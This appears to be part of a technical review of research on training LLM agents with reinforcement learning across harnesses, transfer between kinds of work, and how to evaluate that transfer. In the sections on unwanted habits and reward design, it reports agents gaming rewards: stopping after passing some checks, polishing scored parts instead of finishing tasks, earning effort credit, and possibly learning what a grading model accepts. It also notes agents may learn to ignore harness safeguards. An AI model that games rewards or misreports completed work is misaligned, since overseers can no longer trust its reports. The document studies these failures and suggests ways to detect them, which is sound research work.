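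Including each version equally often is not enough. A set with only harness A and its complete opposite (story, meaningless names, summary) would do that, but a story prompt would always come with meaningless tool names, so an agent could learn one fixed routine for each prompt. The four-harness set avoids this by pairing each prompt with both kinds of tool names. The four unused combinations, such as a plain prompt with ordinary names and a summary, can serve as tests.

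In general, two components with $L$ versions each have $L^2$ pairs of versions. If every pair appears $\lambda$ times, the number of harnesses in the set is

$$N = \lambda L^2$$

The small example has $L = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, so $N = 4$. With three versions per component, $N$ must be a multiple of nine. Nine is too few for five components, because a balanced set for $M$ components needs at least $1 + M(L-1)$ members, which is 11 when $M = 5$. Bai and colleagues therefore used 18 harnesses, in which each version appears six times and each pair of versions from different components appears twice.

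During training, the agent attempted each task through one of the 18 harnesses, chosen at random, and in the next training step through the harness most similar to the first. GRPO compared only rollouts that used the same harness.

### One training harness or eighteen

Bai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models for 300 steps on tasks that involve working with files, using either GRPO or PPO. The single-harness agents used the original version of every component. The researchers then tested all agents on three benchmarks of office and assistant work, using 18 new combinations of the same components, and also using Claude Code. The table shows averages across the three benchmarks.

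| Model and algorithm | Training harnesses | 18 new combinations | Claude Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | | 19.31 | 24.47 | 21.89 |
| 4B, GRPO | 1 | 31.06 | 28.57 | 29.81 |
| 4B, GRPO | 18 | 40.86 | 37.22 | 39.04 |
| 4B, PPO | 1 | 35.09 | 32.72 | 33.91 |
| 4B, PPO | 18 | 38.66 | 35.19 | 36.93 |
| 30B, untrained | | 30.78 | 32.03 | 31.40 |
| 30B, GRPO | 1 | 39.14 | 35.44 | 37.29 |
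| 30B, GRPO | 18 | 44.35 | 41.20 | 42.78 |
| 30B, PPO | 1 | 36.25 | 36.38 | 36.31 |
| 30B, PPO | 18 | 41.15 | 42.64 | 41.89 |

With GRPO, the 4B model's overall average rose from 21.89 to 29.81 after training in one harness and to 39.04 after training in 18. Training in 18 harnesses also did better in the other three comparisons, but by 3.0 to 5.6 points rather than 9.2.

The new combinations are an easier test for the agents trained in 18 harnesses, because those agents had already practised with every version of every component and every pair of versions. One of the test harnesses differs from a training harness only in its workflow. The single-harness agents had never practised with any of the alternative versions. Claude Code is a fairer test because neither group had trained in it, and there the agents trained in 18 harnesses scored 2.5 to 8.7 points higher.

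Training in a single harness improved scores in 10 of 12 cases (three benchmarks for each of four training runs) when the models were run through Claude Code, and training in 18 harnesses improved all 12. The two falls after single-harness training were each about one point, which could easily be chance. One was for the 30B model on PinchBench. The other was for the 4B model on JobBench, a test of professional work, where it scored 6.78 before training, 5.79 after GRPO in one harness and 14.83 after GRPO in 18.

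Training in all 18 harnesses also barely lowered the 30B model's score in the original harness. After GRPO, the model scored 59.63 on ClawGym-Bench through that harness, compared with 59.82 when it had trained there alone. Through Claude Code, it scored 49.62 after training in all 18 and 46.02 after training only in the original. Both of these scores are at least 10 points lower than those in the original harness, but higher than the untrained model's 37.56 through Claude Code.

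The size of the advantage depends on which single harness is used for comparison. Bai and colleagues trained the 4B model separately in three other harnesses from the set. All three resulting agents beat the one trained in the original harness, and the best scored 36.11 when run through Claude Code, only 1.1 points below the agent trained in 18 harnesses. The best agent's training harness combined summarised history with planning and regular progress checks. It may have been more similar to Claude Code than the original harness was, since the original had none of these features. On the new combinations, the 18-harness agent still led the best single-harness agent by 5.1 points.

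A few well-chosen harnesses may provide most of the benefit. On the two benchmarks Bai and colleagues used for this comparison, training in three harnesses that together contained every version of every component gave about three-quarters of the advantage of training in the balanced set of 18, when models were tested through Claude Code. Training in 18 randomly chosen harnesses did worse than training in those three on three of four measures. Training in all 243 did worse than training in the balanced 18, even though the full set included the test combinations. These results fit the KwaiKAT team's view that the kind of variety matters more than the number of harnesses. Still, some of the differences are only a few points, and Bai and colleagues repeated the evaluations three times but reported no spread across training runs.

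### A controlled study with almost no gain

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, found much smaller effects. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on successful attempts at programming tasks through four existing harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on 5,543 recorded rollouts from the same harnesses, covering 183 tasks.

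Their main experiment compared two ways of normalising rewards. Let $r$ be the reward for one attempt at task $x$ through harness $h$. The first method, Within, compares it with other attempts at that task through the same harness. The second, Cross, compares it with attempts through all the harnesses:

$$A^{\text{Within}} = \frac{r-\mu_{x,h}}{\sigma_{x,h}}, \qquad A^{\text{Cross}} = \frac{r-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}$$

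(As in the ordinary GRPO formula, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.)

Suppose an agent attempts a task four times through each of two harnesses, succeeding every time in the first and failing every time in the second. Within gives every attempt an advantage of zero. Cross gives the successes +1 and the failures −1, so the model learns something from the task. Part of what it learns is useless, though, because an agent cannot choose its harness, and some actions in the failed attempts may have been sensible.

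The methods also differ when both harnesses have mixed results. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which three of four attempts succeed in the easy harness and one of four in the hard one.

| Attempt | Within | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the easy harness | +0.58 | +1 |
| Failure in the easy harness | −1.73 | −1 |
| Success in the hard harness | +1.73 | +1 |
| Failure in the hard harness | −0.58 | −1 |

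Within gives most credit to the rare success in the hard harness, while Cross gives all successes equal credit. In Le and colleagues' data, 55% of rollouts had an advantage of zero under Within and none did under Cross. But the Cross advantages contained information about the harness. A classifier given only a rollout's Cross advantage identified its harness 4.5 percentage points more often than with shuffled harness labels. Given Within advantages, it did no better than with shuffled labels.

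This difference had little effect on performance. The average success rate across the four training harnesses rose by 0.48 points with Within and 0.77 with Cross on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The confidence interval for the larger gain, corrected for multiple comparisons, runs from −0.21 to +1.75, so it might be chance. In a fifth, minimal harness that the agents had not trained in, the success rate changed by −0.03 points with Within and +0.13 with Cross. Cross beat Within in that harness by an average of 0.16 points over three pairs of training runs, which is also well within the range of chance.

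The choice of harness affected the success rate more than the choice of model version did. Averaged over the six versions, the success rate was 2.14% through Aider and 9.27% through OpenHands, a difference of 7.13 points. The averages of the six versions differed by only 0.91 points. This doesn't show that harnesses generally matter more than training, because all six versions came from the same model and training had changed it very little. Training had a larger effect in Bai and colleagues' study, where GRPO in 18 harnesses raised the 4B model's overall average by 17 points.

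The result in the fifth harness also doesn't show that the gains failed to transfer. Le and colleagues estimate that, even with eight attempts per task, their test could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 to 1.1 points there. Gains of 0.48 and 0.77 points could have carried over in full without being detected. The study included no agent trained in a single harness, so it cannot show whether training in a variety of harnesses helps.

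### What could explain the difference

The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the size of the gains.

| | Bai and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | Released models | Model fine-tuned on successes in the four harnesses |
| Training rollouts | 38,400 new ones per GRPO run | 5,543 recorded ones |
| Training harnesses | 18 designed variants | Four existing coding harnesses |
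| Test scores before reinforcement learning | 7–51 | 2–9% |
| Main comparison | One harness or 18 | Two ways of normalising rewards |

The choice of baseline explains little of why Le and colleagues' gains were small. They measured from a model that had already been trained in the four harnesses and so might have had less left to learn, but that supervised fine-tuning had raised its average by only 0.15 points. Even measured from the original Qwen3-8B, the gains after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are only 0.6 and 0.9 points. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning after a supervised stage added 4.0 points in ZeroClaw, 4.2 in OpenClaw and 11.4 in Codex, and the agent had trained in all three.

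Training through existing harnesses can also produce large gains. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, the model that Le and colleagues used, with new rollouts through Claude Code, and its score on office-style tasks rose from 18.5 to 42.1. The 30B model gained 14.8 points through Claude Code and 10.0 through OpenClaw. Training it through both at once worked about as well as through either alone. Song and colleagues compared rewards only within each harness, so the Within method doesn't prevent large gains.

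Harnesses designed for training may still be better for transfer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) uses small harnesses built from interchangeable parts for reinforcement learning, rather than production harnesses. Production harnesses contain many instructions and safeguards that the reward does not measure, so an agent may learn to ignore them. It is also hard to change one part of a production harness without affecting others.

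Bai and colleagues' results only partly support this idea. After GRPO through OpenClaw alone, the 4B model scored 33.38 through Claude Code, below the 37.22 of the agent trained in 18 designed harnesses. But the four agents trained in single designed harnesses scored between 28.57 and 36.11, so OpenClaw was a fairly typical single harness. The advantage of the designed set probably comes more from its variety than from its simplicity. How an agent learns from several harnesses can matter too. *Harness-S* (2026) introduced a training method that uses several related harnesses to rescue tasks the agent fails in its main one, and its agent did better through Claude Code and OpenClaw than one trained by GRPO on a fixed mixture.

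Low success rates are a more likely cause of the small gains. Le and colleagues collected attempts at 1,008 tasks but could use only 183. On each of the other tasks, the attempts had either all failed or all succeeded, and for most of these tasks, they had failed in every harness. A low starting score on the test itself does not always prevent learning, though. Song and colleagues trained the 30B model on tasks resembling OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about a large collection of documents, and raised its score there from 8.5 to 21.5. They also generated new rollouts throughout training.

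A model trained on recorded rollouts can learn to favour some actions over others, but it never sees what would happen if it acted differently. Le and colleagues tested this limitation by replacing the recordings once, halfway through a Cross run. This agent scored 0.13 points higher in the fifth harness than the ordinary Cross agent, with a confidence interval from −0.85 to +1.10. But Bai and colleagues collected new attempts far more often, at every step.

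The agents' behaviour also suggests that the training was weak. Le and colleagues compared how often agents took actions such as searching, editing files and running tests. Changing the harness altered this mix at least 59 times as much as Cross training did, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The small number of usable tasks, the old rollouts and a learning rate less than a third of Bai and colleagues' could all have weakened the training. Separating these causes would require training on the same coding tasks with recorded and new rollouts, in one harness and in several.

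## Transfer between kinds of work in larger models

The largest shift considered here is to a new kind of work. Small models trained in one text environment improved little or got worse even when the shift was smaller. In 2026, however, researchers at Surge AI, the data company that built CoreCraft, reported that a much larger model got better at software engineering after training on office tasks.

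### From office tasks to software engineering

In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion of them for each token, on 363 office tasks. The tasks cover 27 categories and involve spreadsheets, documents, calendars, websites and files, but no software engineering. The agent reaches its tools through MCP servers, and a successful attempt usually takes 30 to 40 turns of tool calls. A program then checks the result, such as the contents of a file the agent had to produce, against several criteria.

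The original model rarely completed a task even in four attempts, so the researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 high-scoring attempts at the same tasks by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. They then trained the model with GSPO, a variant of GRPO, for one pass through the tasks. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Test | Before | After | Change | Relation to the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
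| Held-out office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | +17.5 | New instances |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 | +9.6 | Similar work, with some of the same tool servers |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8 | 60.1 | +5.3 | Customer service |
| BFCL-V4 | 55.7 | 59.2 | +3.5 | Function calling |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 | +5.8 | Software engineering |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 | +2.8 | Difficult command-line work |

The best evidence of transfer to another kind of work comes from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent resolves issues in existing software. The scores correspond to 150 and 192 of its 731 tasks, and two equally good models would differ by that much only about 1% of the time. On Terminal-Bench 2, the gain is two or three tasks. Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once, so nobody knows how much the results of a second run would differ.

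The office agent's gain on SWE-Bench Pro is about a third of its in-domain gain, compared with an average of 7–8% in Xi and colleagues' experiments with small models. This suggests broader transfer, although the one-third figure is imprecise because the in-domain score rose from 4 to 11 of only 40 tasks. Model size could explain the difference, but so could the agent's training, which covered 27 categories of task instead of one environment and included examples from a stronger model.

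The office tasks already involved some of the actions needed for software engineering. They included command-line work, and when a tool returned a very long result, the harness saved it to a file for the agent to search. Coding agents also spend much of their time searching files and running commands. SWE-Bench Pro therefore differs from the office tasks more in its purpose and the knowledge it requires than in what the agent has to do at each turn.

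Toolathlon is a weaker test of transfer because it inspired the training tasks, which reuse some of its tool servers and tool descriptions. Surge AI called the training collection "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon" in an earlier post. The researchers also considered Toolathlon scores when choosing the model and its teacher. Training included no Toolathlon tasks, but the average score probably mixes new requests on familiar servers with requests on unfamiliar ones.

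A second and third pass through the 363 tasks did not help and eventually made the agent worse. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a wider variety of tasks might be more useful than further repetition.

### Other explanations for the gains

The starting scores may understate what the original model could do. Qwen, its developer, reports 72.2 on BFCL-V4, 79.5 on τ²-Bench and 49.4 on Terminal-Bench 2, all higher than the scores Mehta and colleagues measured after training. The evaluations used different settings, so the scores are not directly comparable, but some of the improvement may come from the model adapting to Surge AI's set-up.

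The reward also paid for effort. Let $g$ be the share of criteria that an attempt met and $n$ the number of tool calls it made. An attempt with $g$ of at least 0.5 earned $g$. A weaker attempt earned either $g$ or the following amount, whichever was larger:

$$e = 0.05 \times \min(n, 6) + 0.05 \times 1[\text{ended normally}] + 0.05 \times 1[\text{used more than three tools}]$$

An agent that made six calls with four different tools and then stopped normally earned 0.40, whether it met none of the criteria or 35% of them. Most attempts probably made at least six calls, since successful ones took 30 or more turns. Among weak attempts, the reward therefore depended mainly on finishing properly and using several tools.

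Greater effort may explain part of the improvement on Toolathlon. In an earlier evaluation, the score on its office tasks rose from 0.0% to 16.5%. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the reward for effort encouraged the agent to start and finish tasks, though Surge AI had previously listed finishing tasks more reliably among the changes that the reward did not explicitly encourage. Effort is a less convincing explanation for the gains of about 10 points in finance, shopping and technology, where the original model already scored between 25% and 50%.

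The experiment also does not show whether the transfer came from supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Surge AI evaluated models trained with only one of the two stages, but it tested them on the office tasks and three tool-use benchmarks, not on software engineering. When its researchers compared attempts, the habit of making several independent tool calls in one turn appeared only after reinforcement learning. But supervised fine-tuning can also improve performance on unfamiliar tests. *MindForge* fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on another model's attempts to rebuild command-line programs, which improved its scores on seven software-engineering benchmarks absent from its training.

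In *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), Mercor, another company that sells training data, used reinforcement learning alone to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 1,928 tasks from management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. The model's score on 480 separate tasks of the same kind rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. The gains largely carried over to OpenCode, a harness in which the agent worked through code and file tools instead of MCP servers. Mercor also reports gains on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line benchmark, and no clear change on two question-answering tests.

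Mercor also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which transferred better than the larger one to both OpenCode and Terminal-Bench. The company attributes this to the smaller model increasingly running code during training instead of calling the MCP tools, while the larger model's preference didn't change. If so, a shared tool may be enough to explain the transfer, without a broad change in how the agent approaches a task. The result also suggests that larger models don't always transfer better.

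Surge AI and Mercor both have a commercial interest in showing that their data teaches general abilities. Mercor has released its model weights, evaluation records and training script, which makes its scores easier to check, but its training tasks are proprietary. An outside team would need comparable tasks to repeat either experiment.

### A shared way of working

In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) propose that the office agent learned to manage long tasks better. They divide this into four abilities: choosing the right immediate goal, building an accurate picture of the situation, keeping the original requirements in view, and checking that the work is complete. The table gives examples of mistakes the original model made and the trained model avoided.

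| Ability | Mistake in an office task | Mistake in a software task |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a goal | Divided clicks by store views to get a conversion rate, which came out above 100% | Rewrote a function when the software already had a suitable one |
| Building a picture | Treated spreadsheet formulas as missing data | Called a module that the program had not imported |
| Keeping requirements | Chose a first-year course after noting that only second-year courses were allowed | Undid a correct change to satisfy an outdated test |
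| Checking | Treated a list of 44 books as the full catalogue | Removed functions without checking what still used them |

In the course-scheduling task, the original model identified a course as invalid but later added it anyway while repairing an overloaded semester, then claimed that every course met the rules. The trained model moved another course instead. The original model made a similar mistake in the software task. It had written code that preserved certain control characters, as the task required, but changed the code to match an outdated test that required one of them to be removed.

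These abilities could matter in almost any long task. When Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed one successful attempt at an office task, they found 53 goals nested up to ten levels deep. As in other varied training sets, a shortcut that depends on one tool would help with only a small part of the collection, whereas better checking could help across all of it.

Measurements from all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks are consistent with this explanation. The agent ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and ran its first test earlier. It made about as many calls to inspect files and other information as before, but repeated text fell from 22.5% to 14.3% of what it read. It added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416, although a few very large changes by the original model could account for much of that difference.

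The individual examples are more selective. Ritchie and colleagues examined 103 tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed, 77 of them from SWE-Bench Pro. The published scores show a net gain of only 42 tasks there. If the 77 cases come from the same evaluation, the trained model must also have failed about 35 tasks that the original had solved. Those losses could show whether training sometimes made goal-setting or checking worse, but the team did not examine them. (Some of the cases may come from other runs, since the 12 newly solved office tasks outnumber the 11 that the published score implies.)

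A language model located the likely cause of each failure. The researchers checked its reports and developed the four categories as they read. Such categories can describe many successful attempts after the fact, so Ritchie and colleagues treat the link between long office tasks and better software engineering as a hypothesis. The agent may also have picked up some of these habits by imitating Kimi K2.6, but the study doesn't compare the two models' habits.

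### Skills and behaviours in command-line agents

In their study of command-line agents, Yao and colleagues offer a related explanation, which they call agentic compositional generalization. They distinguish skills, which concern a single turn, such as writing a valid search command, from behaviours, which usually extend over several turns, such as abandoning an approach that keeps failing. They hypothesise that earlier training and supervised fine-tuning provide the skills, and that reinforcement learning mainly changes the behaviours that select and combine them. An agent could then use its new behaviours in an untrained domain, provided it already has the skills that the domain requires.

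Yao and colleagues recorded which of 60 skills an 8-billion-parameter agent used on each of 589 tasks, before and after reinforcement learning. Skills that appeared together before training usually still did afterwards, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two patterns. The similarity between tasks, measured by the skills the agent used on them, changed much more, with a correlation of only 0.27. Yao and colleagues conclude that the agent kept its skills but changed when it used them. However, the comparison between tasks is noisier because it has only 60 labels from one attempt for each task, while the comparison between skills has 589 labels for each skill. Two attempts at the same task by an unchanged agent would also differ somewhat.

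Behaviours also predicted success better than skills did. A classifier given the agent's behaviours ranked a randomly chosen solved task above an unsolved one 64% of the time before reinforcement learning and 74% afterwards. Guessing would give 50%. With skills and task categories as input, the figure stayed at about 55%. But some behaviours may result from failure rather than cause it. For example, an agent may repeat a command because it is already stuck.

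The team therefore changed two of the best predictors directly. A penalty for repetition reduced repetition and raised the average score on four benchmarks. A reward for checking before finishing made the agent check more often but brought no further gain. So although the share of attempts with a formal test almost doubled in the office study, more testing may accompany better work without being the main reason for it.

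In a second experiment, the researchers divided their command-line tasks into eight domains and trained one agent on only two, debugging and system administration. On held-out tasks from all eight domains, it solved 49.2%, compared with 32.3% before reinforcement learning and 53.9% for an agent trained on all eight. Judging by the task counts that fit the published percentages, its success rate rose from 32% to 50% in the six untrained domains and from 32% to 48% in the two it was trained on.

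The gain in a domain was as large without practice in it as with practice. But all eight domains use the same command line and harness, and their tasks come from the same synthetic collection. On the ladder, moving between them is a change of task family and therefore in-domain. The result supports the idea that behaviours can carry over between subjects, but it cannot show whether they carry over to a different environment.

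Skills learned earlier seem to limit how much reinforcement learning can add. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the model on about 13,600 attempts each, one covering a narrow range of skills and the other a wide range. The copies scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the one trained on the wider range did clearly better afterwards. The office result fits this pattern if Qwen3.5 already had enough programming skill and mainly needed to apply it more carefully.

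### Reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks

The hypothesis implies that a model with strong skills can begin reinforcement learning without a supervised stage. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used such a model, Kimi K2.7 Code, which has about a trillion parameters and had already been trained extensively. They trained it with GSPO for one pass over 1,000 requests to change existing software and 700 command-line tasks.

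The reward was the share of requested features or criteria that passed the checks, so passing 3 of 12 gave a reward of 0.25. If a change broke anything that had worked before, the reward was zero, even if all 12 checks passed. This meant the agent could not gain reward by breaking old features to add new ones. Partial credit also helped with hard tasks, because a group of failed attempts could still receive different rewards.

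The score rose on all six benchmarks. The intervals in the table are 95% confidence intervals for the gain in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Solved before | Solved after | Gain | Interval | Change from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 439 of 731 | 474 of 731 | +4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 | New tasks in the same format |
| DeepSWE | 35 of 113 | 49 of 113 | +12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 | Larger features |
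| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60 of 89 | 73 of 89 | +14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 | New harness |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1 of 74 | 8 of 66 | +10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 | Harder tasks, open internet |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0 of 66 | 5 of 66 | +7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 | As in Terminal-Bench 3 |
| SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 | +20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 | Much longer projects, new harness |

Some of the individual gains could be due to chance, but a set of differences as large as the one Mehta and colleagues found would occur less than 0.1% of the time if training had no effect. This calculation includes Terminal-Bench 4 but not Terminal-Bench 3, because the newer version is a revision of the older one. Three of the five sets of tasks counted appeared after the team had collected its training data, and the probability for those three alone is 0.4%. Both calculations account for chance variation in the test results but not for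 variation between training runs, because the team did only one run.

The evidence for transfer to a new harness is weaker than the size of the gains suggests. The 14.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is measured against a publicly reported score for the original model, not the team's own run of it, so differences in set-up may have contributed. Using a public baseline can also make a gain look smaller. On DeepSWE, the original model solved 35 tasks in the public results and 30 in the team's run. Both SWE-Marathon results come from the team's own runs, but the gain there is only four tasks.

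All six benchmarks involve coding or command-line work, so the shifts lie mostly in the middle of the ladder. SWE-Bench Pro tests new instances. DeepSWE and the later versions of Terminal-Bench are harder, while SWE-Marathon requires the agent to build complete systems, with up to ten hours for each. Terminal-Bench 3 also covers subjects such as science, hardware and media, and is probably the closest to a new kind of work. The study did not test whether training on code helps with office tasks or customer service.

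The original model's failures help explain the large gains. In the team's DeepSWE run, it failed 83 tasks, but the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In 84% of the failures, all protected behaviour remained intact. Since the benchmark requires everything to work, a small improvement in thoroughness can greatly increase the success rate. If a task has 20 independent requirements and an agent meets each with a probability of 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. Raising the probability to 97% raises the success rate to 54%.

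In one task with 20 requirements, the original model built almost the whole feature but failed 16 of 137 tests because it didn't put two functions where the instructions specified. The trained model passed all 137. In a physics task with no reference answer, the original model assumed that a two-dimensional problem was one-dimensional and tested its program on data based on the same assumption. The trained model constructed a two-dimensional problem with a known solution and used it to find an error.

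After training, the agent's median attempt fell from 150 to 98 steps on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, so the improvement did not simply come from working longer. Mehta and colleagues attribute it to better habits for completing a task, since the original model seemed to have most of the necessary knowledge. As in the office study, their examples all come from tasks that the model solved only after training. But each habit matches something that training rewarded, such as meeting every stated requirement or protecting existing functions, so the mechanism is clearer than in the office study.

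### Unwanted habits

Training can also teach habits that make an agent worse elsewhere. In an early experiment, Yao and colleagues gave half the reward for the share of checks passed and the other half only for passing all of them. An agent that passed eight of ten checks earned 0.4, and one that passed all ten earned 1. When they trained the model with the narrow range of skills this way, its reward and in-domain score rose, but its scores on other benchmarks fell. The agent wrote less and learned to stop after satisfying some of the checks.

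The same reward improved out-of-domain scores when the agent started with a wider range of skills. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model able to solve the whole task is less likely to do only part of it. This may be why partial credit did no visible harm in the coding study, which began with a much stronger model. The environments in the early experiment also had many faulty checks, which could have encouraged other shortcuts.

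Mehta and colleagues had a similar problem while developing the office agent. An earlier reward gave credit for parts of an attempt, and the agent improved those parts instead of completing the task. The team therefore switched to one reward for the whole attempt.

Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes a coding model that learned to think harder and work for more turns on difficult SWE-Bench Pro problems. When the company's staff used the model, they found that it overthought and checked its work excessively. A benchmark that counts only solved tasks would miss this problem, even though someone waiting for a simple change would notice it.

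## How to test the two kinds of generalisation separately

One benchmark score can combine very different results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B for Claw-Eval, a benchmark of practical tasks such as office work and document research. Their method, RTI, corrects some of the agent's mistakes during training so that GRPO has successes to learn from on very hard tasks. On the benchmark's 199 text-only tasks, the success rate rose from 51.51% to 65.20%.

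The researchers based the training set on 20 of those tasks, generating eight variants of each with new names, dates, numbers and documents but the same tools, structure and grading logic. The table shows scores in per cent for these target tasks and for the rest separately, and includes an agent trained on the same variants with ordinary GRPO.

| Claw-Eval tasks | Before | After GRPO | After RTI |
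|---|---|---|---|
| 20 target tasks | 26.25 | 52.50 | 85.00 |
| 179 other tasks | 54.34 | 56.56 | 62.92 |
| All 199 | 51.51 | 56.06 | 65.20 |

(Working backwards from the two lower rows gives 26.2% and 85.6% for the target tasks before and after RTI, so the published figures agree apart from a small discrepancy.)

The target tasks make up a tenth of the benchmark but account for 43% of RTI's overall gain and 57% of GRPO's. GRPO improved the agent by about 4.5 points overall, but by only 2.2 points on tasks it had not been prepared for. The bottom row alone therefore overstates how much GRPO improved the agent at this kind of work in general.

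Chen and colleagues call the 179 other tasks out-of-distribution because training used nothing from their families. But on the ladder of shifts they are new task families within the same benchmark, which this reference counts as in-domain. The training reward and the test also used the same success criterion, a language model's judgement of the work, so some of RTI's 8.6-point gain may come from learning what that judge accepts.

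The paper argues that the smaller gain doesn't show weaker transfer, because some of the 179 tasks are impossible in the test environment and the agent has essentially reached the ceiling. Impossible tasks do limit the score, but the agent's single-attempt score was still below that ceiling. Its success rate averaged 70.73% over allowances of one, two, three and four attempts, so at least that share of the tasks can be solved, and its single-attempt score was nearly eight points lower.

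### Recording what each test shares with training

Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by recording, before training begins, how each planned test differs from the training tasks in its tools, states, goals and harness. In their study of coding tasks, Mehta and colleagues note how each benchmark differs from the training tasks, with descriptions such as "larger features" or "same format; unseen harness". Readers learn much more from these descriptions than from the label "external benchmark".

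The record should also cover graders, and it should be audited. The easiest part of the audit is looking for copied tasks. Mehta and colleagues checked all 1,700 training tasks against their six benchmarks and found none that overlapped with a benchmark task or came from one. Such a check can't rule out subtler overlap. Their training tasks follow the formats of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and the Claw-Eval variants reuse tools and grading logic but no test tasks.

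An audit should therefore have separate entries for the programs behind the tools, the schemas (the tools' names and arguments), the graders and the harness. In Surge AI's study of office tasks, Mehta and colleagues disclose that benchmarks other than Toolathlon also share tool interfaces with the training tasks in places. If a benchmark overlaps only partly, its shared and unshared tasks need separate scores. If the grader is shared, scoring a sample of the answers with a different grader would show whether the agent has mainly learned what the first one rewards.

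Benchmarks released after researchers collected the training data are better, because nobody could have written the training tasks to match them. Four of the six benchmarks in the coding study meet this condition. The starting model may still have seen the test tasks unless the benchmark is also newer than the model's pretraining data, which outside researchers usually can't inspect.

### Baselines and controls

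Every test needs to include the initial policy, run under the same conditions as the trained agent. The initial policy's results must come from fresh attempts, particularly if earlier ones helped to select the tasks. Chen and colleagues chose their 20 target tasks partly because Qwen3.5-9B had rarely solved them, succeeding in three of 60 attempts (5%). When they tested the same model again for the main comparison, it succeeded 26.25% of the time without further training.

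Part of such a rise can come from choosing tasks because the model failed them. A model that solves a task a quarter of the time has an 84% chance of succeeding at most once in three attempts, so the task can easily be mistaken for a nearly impossible one. The test conditions may also have changed between the two measurements. The researchers correctly measured the gain from the later score. The reported gain on the target tasks would have been 80 points instead of 58.75 if they had used the earlier one.

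An agent trained in two stages also needs a control that stops after supervised fine-tuning. Let $s_0$ be the original model's score on some test, $s_{\text{SFT}}$ the score after supervised fine-tuning and $s_{\text{RL}}$ the score after reinforcement learning. The total change is

$$s_{\text{RL}} - s_0 = (s_{\text{SFT}} - s_0) + (s_{\text{RL}} - s_{\text{SFT}})$$

Only the second bracket measures transfer from reinforcement learning. It can be negative even when the total is positive. Surge AI's office agent has no published fine-tuning-only score on software engineering, so its gain there can't be split between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

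Researchers can separate an agent's ability from its familiarity with a harness by testing every version of the model in every harness. Le and colleagues describe a comparison from the Orchard project, which fine-tuned one model on attempts made in the mini-swe-agent harness and another on attempts made in OpenHands. Each model solved 53.5–57.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in its own harness but 19.0–28.0% in the other harness. Testing the original model in both harnesses would show whether training helped or hurt performance in the unfamiliar one.

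Sampling settings can be just as important. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE-preview, a version of it trained further for coding in a harness called R2E-Gym. (DeepSWE-preview is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark.) They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In R2E-Gym, the trained version scored 34.4% and the original 23.9% at the temperatures their developers recommend. At a temperature of zero, the scores were 19.2% and 22.3%, so the same training appeared harmful. In a harness that neither model had trained in, the trained version scored 4 points higher than the original at a temperature of zero.

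Bjarnason and colleagues repeated each test ten times on the same 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model and settings, and a temperature of zero did not remove the variation. Averaging several test runs reduces this noise, but testing whether the training method itself transfers requires repeating the training with different random seeds. Le and colleagues compared two reward calculations in an unfamiliar harness, and the difference was +0.62 points with one seed, +0.05 with another and −0.20 with a third. With only the first seed, this would have looked like a small but useful advantage.

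Researchers should also choose a rule for scoring technical failures before they see which version looks better, and apply it to both models. Eight of the 74 runs by Surge AI's coding agent on Terminal-Bench 3 failed because of the harness. The agent scores 12.1% if those runs are left out and 10.8% if they count as failures, though the conclusion is the same in this case.

### Keeping external scores out of training decisions

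A cross-domain test stops being independent when its results influence training. Even if researchers never train on the test tasks, they may change the reward when the test score falls or stop training when it peaks. The final score then partly reflects how well they tuned the agent to that test.

Choosing the best of several saved versions of an agent can produce an apparent gain by luck alone. In ten identical runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in R2E-Gym but reached 26.4% in its best run. A team that tested ten equally good versions once each and reported the best score could show a similar 2.5-point gain, even if training had taught the agent nothing.

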